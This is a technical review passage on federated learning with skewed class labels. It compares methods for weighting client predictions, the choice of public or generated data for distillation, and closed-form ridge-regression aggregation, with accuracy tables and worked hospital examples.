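In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, each of the 20 clients trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 5,000 private images. The table gives the clients' average accuracy on all ten classes in the best round:

| Classes per client | Ceiling for a client alone | Plain average | UWA | sUWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 21.7% | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 30% | 41.9% | 59.4% | 61.0% |
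| 4 | 40% | 56.8% | 64.7% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| 7 | 70% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |

With two classes per client, UWA reaches 39.5%, almost twice the ceiling, so the clients must have learned some of their missing classes from the weighted predictions. This is still less than half of the 80.8% reached by a model trained on data from all the classes. With nine classes per client, plain averaging scores highest, as we would expect from the error bound when there is little bias. Kovalchuk and colleagues say their methods match averaging in such cases, which is fair for sUWA but less so for UWA, since it is 2 points behind.

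The clients' data overlapped more than they would in a real federation. Twenty clients with 5,000 images each require 100,000 images, but CIFAR-10's training set has only 50,000, so some clients must have held the same images.

The other two datasets gave smaller gains:

| Dataset | Share of classes per client | Plain average | UWA | sUWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 52.7% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
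| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 66.8% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Yahoo Answers | 20% | 49.6% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 50% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 90% | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% |

When each client had a fifth of the classes, plain averaging reached about 50% accuracy on Yahoo and CIFAR-100 but 21.7% on CIFAR-10, so having so few classes does not always make it fail. One likely reason for the difference is that the Yahoo and CIFAR-100 clients started from pretrained networks and trained them only lightly. In the first round, the Yahoo clients made three passes over their data and the CIFAR-100 clients made one, while the CIFAR-10 clients started from random weights and made 20. With lighter training, a model is less likely to assign every input to its own classes with high confidence.

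On CIFAR-100, plain averaging overtakes both weighted methods once clients have half the classes, but on CIFAR-10 it is still 6 points behind sUWA at that stage. Summing over 100 logits may contribute by concentrating the weights on too few clients. However, the CIFAR-100 networks also started with better features, which leaves less bias to correct.

Kovalchuk and colleagues didn't test one class per client, where density weights would have less information to use. A network trained only on cats can be right on every training example by predicting "cat", so its training doesn't teach it to produce different logits for a cat and a truck. To learn the difference, it needs to train on something other than cats.

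### Giving clients an "unknown" class

*Towards Addressing Label Skews in One-Shot Federated Learning* (Diao, Li and He, 2023) proposed FedOV, a method that lets clients answer "unknown". The clients communicate only once, and then their models vote. Each client adds an "unknown" class and trains its model to put artificial outliers into it. The client makes these outliers by corrupting its own images, then uses adversarial training to alter them so that they are harder to recognise as outliers. A client with only cat images now has to learn to separate them from damaged cat images. Whether this also teaches it to label dogs as unknown depends on how closely the damaged images resemble other classes.

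Mohamad, Neubert and Argayo (2022), in *FedOS*, took images for the "unknown" class from a generator trained on many kinds of TinyImageNet pictures. Clients averaged their weights as in FedAvg, and testing ignored the "unknown" output. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, where many clients have a single class, FedOS reached a relative accuracy of 69.1% after 500 rounds, against 60.8% for FedAvg. The baseline for these figures is apparently a model trained on pooled data. A simpler method that only reweights each client's images scored 69.0%, so the generated images had no clear advantage in this test.

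FedCC, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, uses the public dataset instead of artificial outliers. In each round, a client does the following.

1. It trains on the combined predictions from the previous round, except in the first round.
2. It trains on its private data.
3. It uses the resulting model to assign targets to the public examples. A target gives probability a(x) to the model's best guess among the client's well-represented classes and 1 − a(x) to "unknown".
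4. It trains on both sets together. The loss is the cross-entropy on the private data plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy on the public examples.
5. It sends the server its predictions, which now have C + 1 entries.

The weight a(x) depends on two entropies. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. Ye and colleagues show the model a picture of a single solid colour, which contains no evidence for any class, to find out which classes it favors anyway. After mixing in 0.1% of a uniform distribution, they compute the entropy H_0 of the result. With H(x) for the entropy of the prediction on x and J for the number of well-represented classes,

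a(x) = (H_0 − min(H_0, H(x))) / (H_0 + log(C − J + 1))

The weight a(x) increases with the model's certainty about x, but its maximum depends on how many classes the client has. If C = 10 and the model spreads its prediction on the solid-colour picture evenly over the client's classes, a completely certain prediction gets a weight of 0.47 with five classes, 0.24 with two and 0.004 with one. With one class, a public picture of a cat therefore gets a target of 99.6% "unknown", even at the client whose only class is cats.

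Labeling the public cats "unknown" does limited damage. In Ye and colleagues' one-class test, the cat client has about 4,500 private pictures, all cats, and about 500 of the 5,000 public pictures are also cats. The private pictures contribute a total weight of 1 to the loss. The public pictures contribute 0.2, of which cats account for a tenth, or 0.02. About 98% of the weight on cat pictures therefore trains the client to answer "cat", while almost all the weight on other pictures trains it to answer "unknown". It learns to detect cats because the public dataset supplies the pictures of other things that the client lacks.

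The server then gives each client a weight proportional to one minus its "unknown" probability. It averages the predictions with these weights, removes the "unknown" entry and rescales the rest to add up to one. In the opening example, suppose the clients now respond to the cat as follows:

| Clients | Own prediction | Other held class | "Unknown" | Weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with cats | cat 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
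| 4 with dogs but no cats | dog 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 12 with neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The combined prediction is now 90% cat and 4% dog. The dog clients lose influence both because they give "dog" less probability and because their predictions carry less weight.

With ten clients and one CIFAR-10 class each, FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy, while the weight-averaging methods described earlier stayed at or below 12.7%. The prediction-sharing methods FedMD and FedDF did no better, at 10.7% and 11.7%. With two classes per client, FedCC reached 68.2%, while several other prediction-sharing methods reached about 50%. FedCC's lead depends on severe skew, and at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 it scored 74.7% while several baselines reached about 76%.

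### What the 67.3% measures

After the last round, all clients send their models to the server, which runs every model on each test image and combines the predictions with the same weighting rule. The 67.3% is the accuracy of ten networks' combined predictions, and no single network reached it. A hospital that wanted a combined diagnosis would have to send the X-ray to the server or keep a copy of all ten models. Sending the models also gives up the small messages and private model designs that sharing only predictions allows. Ye and colleagues attribute this way of testing to FedMD and FedOV, but Li and Wang measured the accuracy of each client's own model in FedMD.

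The score also can't be compared with the 39.5% for UWA, which is an average over clients' own models. With FedCC, a client's own model probably never learns to predict its missing classes. The combined predictions in step 1 cover all ten classes, but in step 4 the client trains on the same public pictures with targets that allow only its own classes or "unknown". This is the last training before the vote, so it works against what the client has just learned about other classes.

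Ye and colleagues don't report how well ten clients would do if they trained their detectors once, without exchanging predictions, and then voted. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the 15 rounds of communication contribute.

The clients' own models were also tested on CIFAR-100, both on each client's own classes and on all 100. With ten classes per client, FedCC scored 77.9% on all 100 classes and FedAvg scored 7.2%. However, the scoring counted "unknown" as correct for any image whose class was not well represented at the client. A model that answered "unknown" to every image would therefore score 90%, because each client is missing 90 of the 100 classes.

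FedCC scored 76.6% on the client's own ten classes, which contributes 7.7 points to the full test. If the client never correctly names a missing class, its ordinary accuracy is about 8%, below the 10% ceiling for a client on its own. The gain over FedAvg's 72.3% on the client's own classes is still useful. Rejecting unfamiliar images is also valuable in a hospital, though a client that can do this may still be unable to recognise the disease.

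### Other rules for choosing whom to trust

A server can also try to improve the average after computing it. DS-FL, a method from Itahara and colleagues, sharpens the averaged probabilities to lower their entropy. This helps when the correct class already has the highest probability, but only by a small margin. In the opening example, "dog" is ahead at 0.19 to 0.18, and sharpening would increase its lead. With one class per client, every class averages 10%, so sharpening changes nothing.

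In Shao, Wu and Zhang's Selective-FD (2024), clients withhold predictions on public examples that look unlike their own data, whereas UWA and FedCC only reduce a client's weight. The server also discards combined predictions that remain ambiguous. If the dog clients recognised the cat as unfamiliar, they would send nothing, so their certainty about "dog" would not distort the combined prediction.

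Some methods treat low entropy as a sign that a client knows the class it predicts. *Towards a Larger Model via One-Shot Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Client Models* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, FedOL, which trains a large server model after a single exchange of predictions. The server keeps only each client's lowest-entropy predictions and counts each one as +1 for the predicted class and −1 for every other class. It weights these votes by the average probability the client gives each class over the public dataset, then trains its own model using the winning classes as labels. As that model improves, the server adds the model's votes to the clients' and gradually admits less certain predictions.

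FedOL's filter ranks each of a client's predictions only against that client's other predictions. This is safer than comparing predictions across clients, because in the opening example the dog clients' 95% confidence in their answer for the cat gives lower entropy than the cat clients' 90%. The filter removes a dog client's answer for the cat if the client is even more certain about real dogs. But the class weights indicate which classes a client tends to predict, not whether a particular picture belongs to one of them. If the filter removes nothing, a client with only dogs gets a high weight for "dog" because it gives that answer to every picture.

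Clients could also use their labelled data to learn which predictions to rely on. *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning* (2024) proposes FENS, which replaces fixed averaging with a trained aggregator, a model that takes all the clients' predictions as input. When the cat clients predict "cat" at 0.9 and the dog clients predict "dog" at 0.95, the aggregator could learn from labelled examples that the picture is usually a cat. FENS beat the best one-shot baseline by 11.4 to 26.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.7 to 15.4 points on CIFAR-100. Clients have to download the whole ensemble and take part in further training, so FENS needed 3.6 to 4.3 times as much communication as the one-shot methods. Even a trained aggregator would fail if each client made the same prediction for every picture, because its inputs would never change.

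Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, judge predictions at the client instead of at the server and don't use public data. Each client has a private model and a smaller proxy model, which it trains to imitate the private one. The server averages the proxies' weights, and the client then distils the averaged proxy into its private model on its own data. For each image, with p as the private model's prediction and q as the proxy's, they define

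E = ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)] / (H(p) + H(q))

E is high when both models are confident but predict different classes. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 99% and 1% and the other gives them 1% and 99%, E is about 40. If the probabilities are instead 60% and 40% for one model and 40% and 60% for the other, E is only 0.06. Distillation gives less weight to images whose E is above the average for their batch.

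FedeKD mainly protects a client from poor predictions by other clients. On CIFAR-10 with six clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, accuracy was 55 points lower under FedAvg than under local training alone, but only 0.3 points lower under FedeKD. Across four classification datasets and three levels of skew, FedeKD's average effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.3. Local training must have scored at least 55% for accuracy to fall by 55 points, which suggests that each client was tested on its own mixture of classes. Such tests are unlikely to show whether clients learned any classes missing from their own data. There is little reason to expect that they did, because each client distils only on images of classes it already has.

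### When confidence is a poor guide to knowledge

A model's confidence measures how much better one known class fits than the others, so it can be high when none of them is right. Density weights and "unknown" classes are meant to measure whether an input is familiar, but this depends on the features the network has learned. A client with dogs and trucks can tell them apart by fur, legs or wheels. If its network has learned no other features, a cat produces the logits of a typical dog, and UWA gives the client's confident wrong answer full weight. Missing classes that resemble one of the client's own are therefore the most likely to get confident wrong predictions and the hardest to detect. Kovalchuk and colleagues report averages over all classes, which don't show how much of UWA's remaining error comes from confusing similar classes.

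A client may also give a low-confidence prediction because it knows the relevant classes. If an X-ray fits tuberculosis and pneumonia equally well, a hospital that has seen many cases of both should predict 50–50. A hospital with only tuberculosis cases may predict 100% tuberculosis. An entropy filter that compared the two would keep the second prediction, which is worse. UWA might have the same problem, since logits halfway between two clusters look atypical of both.

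A client may also have seen a class but not all of its subclasses. If its only large carnivores are wolves, it should ideally still answer "large carnivore" for a lion. The networks that Su and colleagues tested were right far more often than chance on unseen subclasses, so a client's prediction on an unfamiliar picture can still be useful. Reducing the wolf client's weight does little harm if another client has lions, but if none does, the server would be suppressing useful guesses.

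FedCC can underestimate a client's knowledge because it treats a class as well represented only if the model gives it more than 2% probability on the solid-colour picture. A client whose prediction was spread evenly over 50 or more classes would have no well-represented class, however many images it had of each.

All of these weights also depend only on how clients compare with one another. UWA's weights add up to one even if the picture is unfamiliar to every client, so the client with the least unusual logits gets the most weight. FedCC has a similar problem when it removes the "unknown" entry. Suppose ten clients with one class each classify a picture from a class none of them has. Nine give "unknown" a probability of 99%, and the tenth gives "unknown" 97% and "cat" 3%. After weighting and rescaling, the combined prediction is 50% "cat", and all ten clients train on it.

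## What must the shared examples contain?

Even a well-weighted combined prediction only gives a client target scores for one public example. What the client learns about other inputs depends on how those inputs resemble the public examples. The same public data can transfer one client's knowledge but not another's, as a small example shows.

### Two hospitals and two signs

Suppose two hospitals rate the severity of a lung disease from two signs on an X-ray, with strengths x_1 and x_2. The correct rating is 3x_1 + 2x_2. Each hospital trains a linear model w · x with weights that start at zero. Hospital A's patients show only the first sign, so A learns the weights (3, 0). Hospital B's patients show only the second, so B learns (0, 2).

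The hospitals then follow FedMD by averaging their ratings of public X-rays, training to match the averages, and training on their own data again. Suppose every public X-ray shows only the first sign, at strength 1. A rates it 3 and B rates it 0, so the target is 1.5. Gradient descent on such X-rays can change only the first weight. B moves to (1.5, 2), while A drops to (1.5, 0) and then returns to (3, 0) on its own data. The next target is 2.25. B's error halves every round, so B approaches the correct weights, but A never learns about the second sign.

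| Signs on the public X-rays | A's final weights | B's final weights |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Second only | (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Some X-rays with each sign alone | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Both on every X-ray, equally strong | (3, −0.5) | (0.5, 2) |

In the last row, the public X-rays constrain only the sum of the two weights. At first, A rates such an X-ray 3 and B rates it 2, and no weighted average of these can reach the correct 5. The hospitals settle on 2.5, and A's weight for the second sign is now negative, which is worse than its initial zero.

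More generally, gradient descent on public examples x_i changes a linear model's weights to

w + Σ_i a_i x_i

for some numbers a_i. Any part of w that is perpendicular to all the public examples stays as it was. This is why the wolf client needed public pictures that varied in the relevant features, but not pictures of lions. When the whole network trains, the features change too, so the limit is less strict.

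### What repeated distillation converges to

*Towards Model-Agnostic Federated Learning Using Knowledge Distillation* (Afonin and Karimireddy, 2021) studies the case without a public dataset. Two clients exchange models, and each runs the other's model on its own private data, which takes the place of the public examples.

They used kernel ridge regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts a number for a new input from the labels of similar training inputs:

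f(x) = k_xᵀ (K + cI)⁻¹ y

K contains the similarities between training inputs, k_x contains the similarities between x and the training inputs, and y contains the labels. The constant c sets the strength of a penalty that keeps predictions small. Different kernels represent different network designs. The goal is for each client to learn the function it would get by training on both datasets with its own kernel.

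In the simplest scheme, client 1 trains on its own labels. Client 2 then runs this model on its own inputs and trains on the resulting predictions. Client 1 does the same with client 2's model, and the cycle repeats. After t round trips, client 1's model is

f_t(x) = l_xᵀ (cI + L_11)⁻¹ Rᵗ y_1, where R = M_12 (cI + M_22)⁻¹ L_21 (cI + L_11)⁻¹

L contains similarities computed with client 1's kernel, and M contains those computed with client 2's. Each block's subscripts indicate which clients' inputs it compares, and l_x corresponds to k_x. Afonin and Karimireddy prove that the predictions shrink to zero for every input as t grows, so the clients eventually lose even what client 1 had learned at the start.

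A linear model without the penalty shows why. Suppose client 1's inputs all lie along one line and client 2's along another, at an angle φ. Each transfer keeps only the part of the weight vector that points along the receiver's line, so a round trip multiplies the vector's length by cos² φ. At 30 degrees, 75% of the length remains after one round trip and about 6% after ten. At 60 degrees, 25% remains after one round trip. At 90 degrees, as with the two hospitals, nothing remains after the first transfer. In the full theory, the decay is faster when the clients' data are less similar, when their kernels differ more and when the penalty is stronger.

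The result assumes two clients, squared-error loss, and fixed kernels, which means the clients never learn new features. It also assumes that client 1 never returns to its true labels after the first step. Without the penalty, knowledge can survive in directions that both datasets cover.

Reusing the true labels prevents the collapse. In a second scheme, each client trains on the average of its true labels and the other client's predictions. The models then converge to a nonzero limit, though it still differs from the solution for the pooled data. FedMD's revisit step also reuses the private labels, which probably helps in a similar way.

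Afonin and Karimireddy found a way to recover the pooled solution's predictions on both clients' data. They run the first scheme twice, starting once from each client, and combine all the models by adding and subtracting them in turn. For the two hospitals, adding the first two models is enough: (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2). When the clients' data overlap, the first sum counts the shared part twice, and the later terms correct this. In general, the exact solution requires infinitely many models. On a synthetic linear problem, 500 models matched pooled training.

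They also tested neural networks on MNIST, with one client holding mainly the digits 0 to 4 and the other mainly 5 to 9. As predicted, accuracy fell with repeated distillation in the first scheme but not in the second. Differences in data did more harm than differences in network design. The second scheme still beat FedAvg when the data were strongly skewed.

Afonin and Karimireddy also argue that two clients with no classes in common can't transfer any information, because each model's predictions on the other's classes are meaningless. But their formula guarantees zero transfer only if the similarities in L_21 are zero, and pictures from different classes, such as wolves and lions, can have a good deal in common.

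### Does it matter which pictures clients share?

Lin and colleagues tested several sources of images for FedDF, in which the server distils the clients' models into a global one. When the clients held CIFAR data, accuracy was similar whether the server used photos from other datasets or images from a generator, but it dropped sharply with random noise. In another test, on CIFAR-100, the server used only ImageNet classes that the clients didn't have. The number of these classes made little difference, and even 1% of the images, about half as many as one client held, gave reasonable results.

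However, FedDF needs less from the shared examples because it starts from averaged weights, which already contain much of what the clients learned. These tests also used a Dirichlet parameter of 1. FedAvg reached 76% on CIFAR-10 at that setting, compared with 62% at the more skewed setting of 0.1, so averaging left less knowledge to transfer through the shared examples.

Sattler, Korjakow and colleagues (2021), in *FEDAUX*, ran a harder test with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, where almost all of a client's data comes from one class. Their method, FedAUX, extends FedDF in two ways:

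1. Before federated training, the server trains a feature extractor on the unlabelled public pictures.
2. Each client trains a small classifier on these features to tell its own images from a fifth of the public pictures. The classifier's output on each remaining public picture is the client's weight when the server averages the logits.

They used 40 clients with CIFAR-10 data and varied the public pictures. The middle column adds only the first step to FedDF.

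| Public pictures | FedDF | FedDF with pretraining | FedAUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (similar photos) | 27.9% | 43.0% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 71.5% |
| Dogs | 28.9% | 41.1% | 71.8% |
| Devices | 26.3% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| Structures | 30.2% | 36.7% | 64.1% |
| House numbers | 28.1% | 29.6% | 43.7% |

Plain FedDF gave poor results with every public set of pictures, so the choice of set hardly mattered. When each client has nearly one class, an unweighted average of the clients' outputs is a bad target on any picture. When the server weighted the clients, the gap between the best and worst public sets grew to 33 points. Pictures of house numbers vary little in the features that distinguish animals and vehicles, so the poor result with them fits the linear argument.

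### Must the missing classes be among them?

The shared examples may not need to include every class the clients are learning. FedAUX reached 71.8% on CIFAR-10 when its shared examples were all pictures of dogs, while a model that recognised only dogs would score 10%. FedMD's subclass test also used public pictures from outside the private classes. But FedAUX clients send their weights as well as the small classifiers, so the global model may have gained some knowledge of ships and trucks from the weights. The scores also don't show whether each client's own model kept this knowledge.

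Including the missing class in the shared examples can still help. *Asynchronous Federated Continual Segmentation with Evolving Clients and Label Spaces* (2025) tests a method that distils models for outlining organs and tumours in CT scans. When the server replaced a general set of abdominal scans with one rich in liver disease, the Dice score for liver tumours, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines, rose from 42.5% to 50.8%. Using only half of the new set made results substantially worse. The two sets differ in more than their tumours, so covering the missing class may not explain the whole gain.

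None of these studies ran a cleaner test, which would remove one class from the public set and measure accuracy on that class at the clients that lack it.

The number of examples also matters, especially when clients exchange only predictions. Kovalchuk and colleagues varied it on Yahoo Answers, giving each client three of the ten topics. Increasing the number of public questions from 500 to 2,000 raised accuracy by about 17 points, regardless of how much private data clients had. Adding private data had a smaller effect, but beyond 2,000 public questions, accuracy improved only if clients also had more private data. However, *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) found that larger public sets leak more about the clients' data.

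### How much of the gain comes from the extra data?

A public dataset is also additional training material, which FedAvg doesn't normally get. Sattler and colleagues therefore gave the pretrained feature extractor to the other methods as well. With 20 clients, 80% of them taking part in each round, and STL-10 as the public set, the results were:

| Method | Dirichlet 0.01 | Dirichlet 100 (nearly i.i.d.) |
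|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 28.9% | 82.3% |
| FedAvg with pretraining | 38.4% | 89.6% |
| FedDF | 30.6% | 81.5% |
| FedDF with pretraining | 48.1% | 88.9% |
| FedAUX | 78.5% | 89.0% |

With nearly i.i.d. data, pretraining accounts for almost all of the gain, and FedAvg benefits as much as FedDF. Under severe skew, pretraining adds 17.5 points to FedDF and weighting adds another 30.4. The weights also depend on the public images, because clients need them to learn to tell their own data from other data. Sattler and colleagues conclude that comparing distillation with averaging methods that have no public data has limited merit.

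If the shared examples have labels, clients can train on them. Zhao and colleagues gave each of ten clients 4,000 CIFAR-10 images from a single class and set aside other images for a shared set with equal numbers from every class. When every client added 4,000 shared images to its own, FedAvg reached 74.1% accuracy, up from 44% without sharing. With 10,000 shared images, it reached 78.7%.

They also tried sending each client only part of the shared set, along with a model the server had already trained on all of it. When each client received 2,000 of the 4,000 images, accuracy still rose by about 30 points. Their headline result of 30 points from "5%" shared data counts only the images each client receives, as a share of the clients' combined 40,000. The server has to collect all 4,000, or 10%.

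About half of this gain required no collaboration. The server's starting model, trained on the 4,000 shared images alone, reached about 60%. The clients' 40,000 private images then raised accuracy to roughly 73%. Sharing also gives each client 200 images of every class it previously lacked, so the k/C ceiling no longer applies, even to a client training alone.

This would require the ten hospitals to find labelled X-rays of all ten diseases that everyone may use. Distillation needs only unlabelled X-rays, but a specialised field may not have those either.

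### Generating the examples instead

Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, reviewed 51 studies published from 2020 to 2025, 77% of which used generated, synthetic or hybrid examples. That share doesn't describe federated distillation as a whole, because the review selected studies for their use of synthetic, generated or curated examples. The most common tool was a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator against a second network that is trained to detect generated images. Only 4% of the studies released any of their synthetic examples, which makes it hard for others to check what the examples contained.

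A generator may itself depend on public data. The generator that worked well in FedDF had already been trained on a large photo collection, and such a collection may not exist for a rare lung disease.

Other methods use the clients' models to train the generator. In FedGen, which Zhu, Hong and Zhou introduced in 2021, the server trains a small generator to produce features that the clients' last layers assign to a chosen class. Clients train on these features along with their own data, so a hospital without emphysema cases receives artificial emphysema features. DENSE and Co-Boosting generate whole images after clients have uploaded their models once. DENSE uses the images to distil the clients' average prediction into a server model. Co-Boosting also searches for images that are hard for the combined model to classify and uses them to adjust each client's weight in that model.

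These generators learn only from the clients' models. A model that predicts "cat" for every picture gives the generator no information about what a cat looks like. Severe skew may therefore harm the generated examples as well as the predictions on them.

### Using no shared examples at all

In *CRAD* (Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues, 2026), clients send their whole models to each other without a server. Each client runs the models it receives on its own images, as in Afonin and Karimireddy's analysis, rather than on public or generated examples. It then trains on both its true labels and its peers' combined predictions, so training keeps returning to the true labels. A hospital without emphysema cases can learn about the disease only from the emphysema scores that other models give to its X-rays of other diseases.

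CRAD combines the peers' predictions separately for each class. It first drops peers with too few training images of the class, then gives each remaining peer the weight

(n + 4) / (a (1 − a))

Here n is the number of images of the class on which the peer tested its model, and a is the model's accuracy on them after adding two correct and two wrong answers. More test images increase the weight. But the formula gives a peer with 10% accuracy the same weight as one with 90%, because the two accuracy estimates are equally precise. To guard against this, CRAD also drops the half of the peers whose probabilities for the class are furthest from the weighted average.

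That filter can remove the client with the most relevant training data. For one picture of a bird, a client trained on 1,798 bird images gave the correct class a probability of 60.7%. Clients with less training on birds pulled the average down to 37.6%. CRAD dropped the 60.7% prediction, and the final target gave "bird" only 24.2%.

Overall, though, the method did well. The table shows the average accuracy of ten clients' own models on all classes, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. PathMNIST contains microscope images of nine kinds of colon tissue. FedGD replaces public examples with generated ones.

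| Method | Shared examples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 500 public | 71.7% | 36.2% | 86.6% |
| FedGD | 500 generated | 67.9% | 30.5% | 82.9% |
| Peers weighted equally | None | 77.2% | 41.5% | 87.6% |
| CRAD | None | 78.6% | 48.2% | 89.4% |

Even with equal weights, running the peers' models on private images beat FedMD on all three datasets. But FedMD had only 500 public images, a tenth as many as Li and Wang used per round. Kovalchuk and colleagues gained so much by going from 500 to 2,000 examples that a larger public set might have raised FedMD's accuracy to the same level. Bilbeisi and colleagues didn't separately test classes that a client lacks entirely, but on the rarest CIFAR-10 class, CRAD reached about 56%, compared with 47% for equal weights.

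Doing without shared examples greatly increases communication. On CIFAR-10, a CRAD client sent 194 MB per round, compared with 0.38 MB for FedMD, and its peers could see its network design. CRAD also became much less accurate as the pool of clients grew. With ten clients active per round, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.2% for a pool of 20, 29.9% for 50 and 22.2% for 100. In a larger pool, each client has fewer images of its own, and those are the only examples it can use to learn from its peers.

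## Can clients send something more useful than weights or predictions?

Averaging and distillation both start from models that clients trained on their own few classes, so the server has to correct the resulting distortions. Clients could instead send summaries of their data and leave the training to the server. For one simple kind of classifier, these summaries are small, and the server gets exactly the classifier it would get by training on the pooled data.

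### Two sums per client

All clients use the same encoder, a pretrained network that they leave unchanged, to turn each image into d features. Let X be a matrix with one row of features per image. Let Y have one row per image too, with a 1 in the column of the image's class and 0 in the others. Ridge regression finds the weights W, with one column per class, that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The classifier therefore tries to give each image a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class, while λ keeps the weights small. This loss is quadratic, so gradient descent is unnecessary. Setting the gradient, −2Xᵀ(Y − XW) + 2λW, to zero gives

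W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

The images enter this formula only through two products. XᵀX is the sum of h hᵀ over all images, where h is an image's feature vector, and column c of XᵀY is the sum of h over the images of class c. A sum over all images equals the sum of the clients' own sums, whichever client has which image. If client k sends A_k = X_kᵀX_k and B_k = X_kᵀY_k, the server can compute

W = (Σ_k A_k + λI)⁻¹ Σ_k B_k

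This is exactly the pooled solution. *Accelerating Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Closed-form Classifiers* (Fanì, Camoriano and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, Fed3R, on this identity.

A hospital without emphysema cases sends a column of zeros for emphysema. Its X-rays still affect the emphysema weights through A_k, because ridge regression treats them as examples that should score 0 for emphysema. FedAvg's clients lower the scores of missing classes for the same reason, but they do it for many steps with nothing to counteract it. Here the server balances the effects of all clients' examples in a single calculation. Missing subclasses pose no special difficulty either, because one client's wolves and another's lions add to the same column.

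### Two hospitals with one disease each

Suppose hospital A has one tuberculosis X-ray with features (3, 1), hospital B has one pneumonia X-ray with features (1, 1), and λ = 1. The hospitals send:

- A: the matrix [9 3; 3 1], a tuberculosis column of (3, 1) and a pneumonia column of (0, 0)
- B: the matrix [1 1; 1 1], a tuberculosis column of (0, 0) and a pneumonia column of (1, 1)

The matrices add up to [10 4; 4 2], and adding λI gives [11 4; 4 3]. The server solves for the weights and gets (5, −1)/17 for tuberculosis and (−1, 7)/17 for pneumonia. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the two classifiers that the hospitals fit alone, and with the average of the two.

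| Classifier | Tuberculosis X-ray: score for tuberculosis / pneumonia | Pneumonia X-ray: score for tuberculosis / pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A alone | 0.91 / 0 | 0.36 / 0 |
| Hospital B alone | 0 / 1.33 | 0 / 0.67 |
| Average of the two | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.33 |
| Solved from the sums | 0.82 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.35 |

The averaged classifier misclassifies tuberculosis as pneumonia. A classifier trained on both hospitals' data needs two negative weights to separate the diseases, but nothing in either hospital's data alone would produce a negative weight.

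After the server sends W back, every client has the same classifier and doesn't train it further, so the forgetting that follows each round of FedAvg can't occur.

### Message size and absent clients

Because A_k is symmetric, a client needs to send only d(d+1)/2 numbers for it, plus dC for B_k. With 100 classes and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, that is about 183,000 numbers, or 0.73 MB. In Kovalchuk and colleagues' work, clients that shared predictions sent 50 MB on CIFAR-100. Clients that don't yet have the encoder must also download it, which is about 47 MB for a ResNet-18.

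*One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) points out that if some clients never respond, the server still gets the exact solution for the data of those that did. That is little help if the only hospital with emphysema cases does not respond, because the emphysema weights are all zero. But the server can add that hospital's sums whenever they arrive. *VAFL* (2026) describes two methods, AFCL and CALM, that use this kind of updating to add new classes later.

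### Accuracy as the skew grows

He, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *AFL*, have each client solve its own regression and send the weights W_k along with A_k. For two clients, their rule for combining the weights simplifies to

W = (A_1 + A_2)⁻¹ (A_1 W_1 + A_2 W_2)

This rule multiplies each client's weights by a matrix, rather than by a single number as FedAvg does, so a client has more influence over the combinations of features that vary most in its data. The result is the same as that from adding the sums, except that AFL also removes the penalty λ. Clients with fewer images than features can't solve their regressions without a penalty, so each one adds a constant γ to the diagonal of A_k, and the server subtracts the total at the end. With 1,000 clients and γ = 100, AFL scored 49.6% on CIFAR-100 without this subtraction and 58.6% with it.

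He et al. compared AFL with FedAvg using 100 clients and a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on ImageNet. They froze the encoder in both methods, so FedAvg trained only the last layer.

| Split of CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | AFL |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Dirichlet 1 | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| Dirichlet 0.1 | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Dirichlet 0.01 | 33.1% | 58.6% |
| Dirichlet 0.005 | 24.7% | 58.6% |

AFL's accuracy stays constant, as the derivation requires. When He and colleagues divided the images among 1,000 clients instead of 100, at a parameter of 0.1, AFL's accuracy again stayed constant, while FedAvg's fell from 56.6% to 41.0%. AFL took about four minutes of computing, and the methods based on gradient descent took more than eight hours.

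### How much does pre-training help by itself?

The FedAvg column also shows how well pretrained features protect against skew. FedAvg loses only about one point when the parameter is lowered to 0.1, but it loses 33 points at 0.005, so good features alone don't help much once clients lack nearly all the classes. Sattler and colleagues' tests of FedAvg with a pretrained encoder also suggest this.

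With pretrained features, changes to local training also made less difference. FedNTD clearly beat FedAvg in several tests on networks trained from scratch, but in He and colleagues' experiments it scored 32.6% at a parameter of 0.01, slightly below FedAvg.

These experiments probably overstate how much an encoder can help with classes missing from its own training data, such as a rare lung disease. ImageNet has many labelled photos of dogs, cats, ships and trucks, so the encoder had usually been trained on the CIFAR-10 classes that a client lacked. TinyImageNet, another dataset in these tests, consists of shrunken ImageNet photos.

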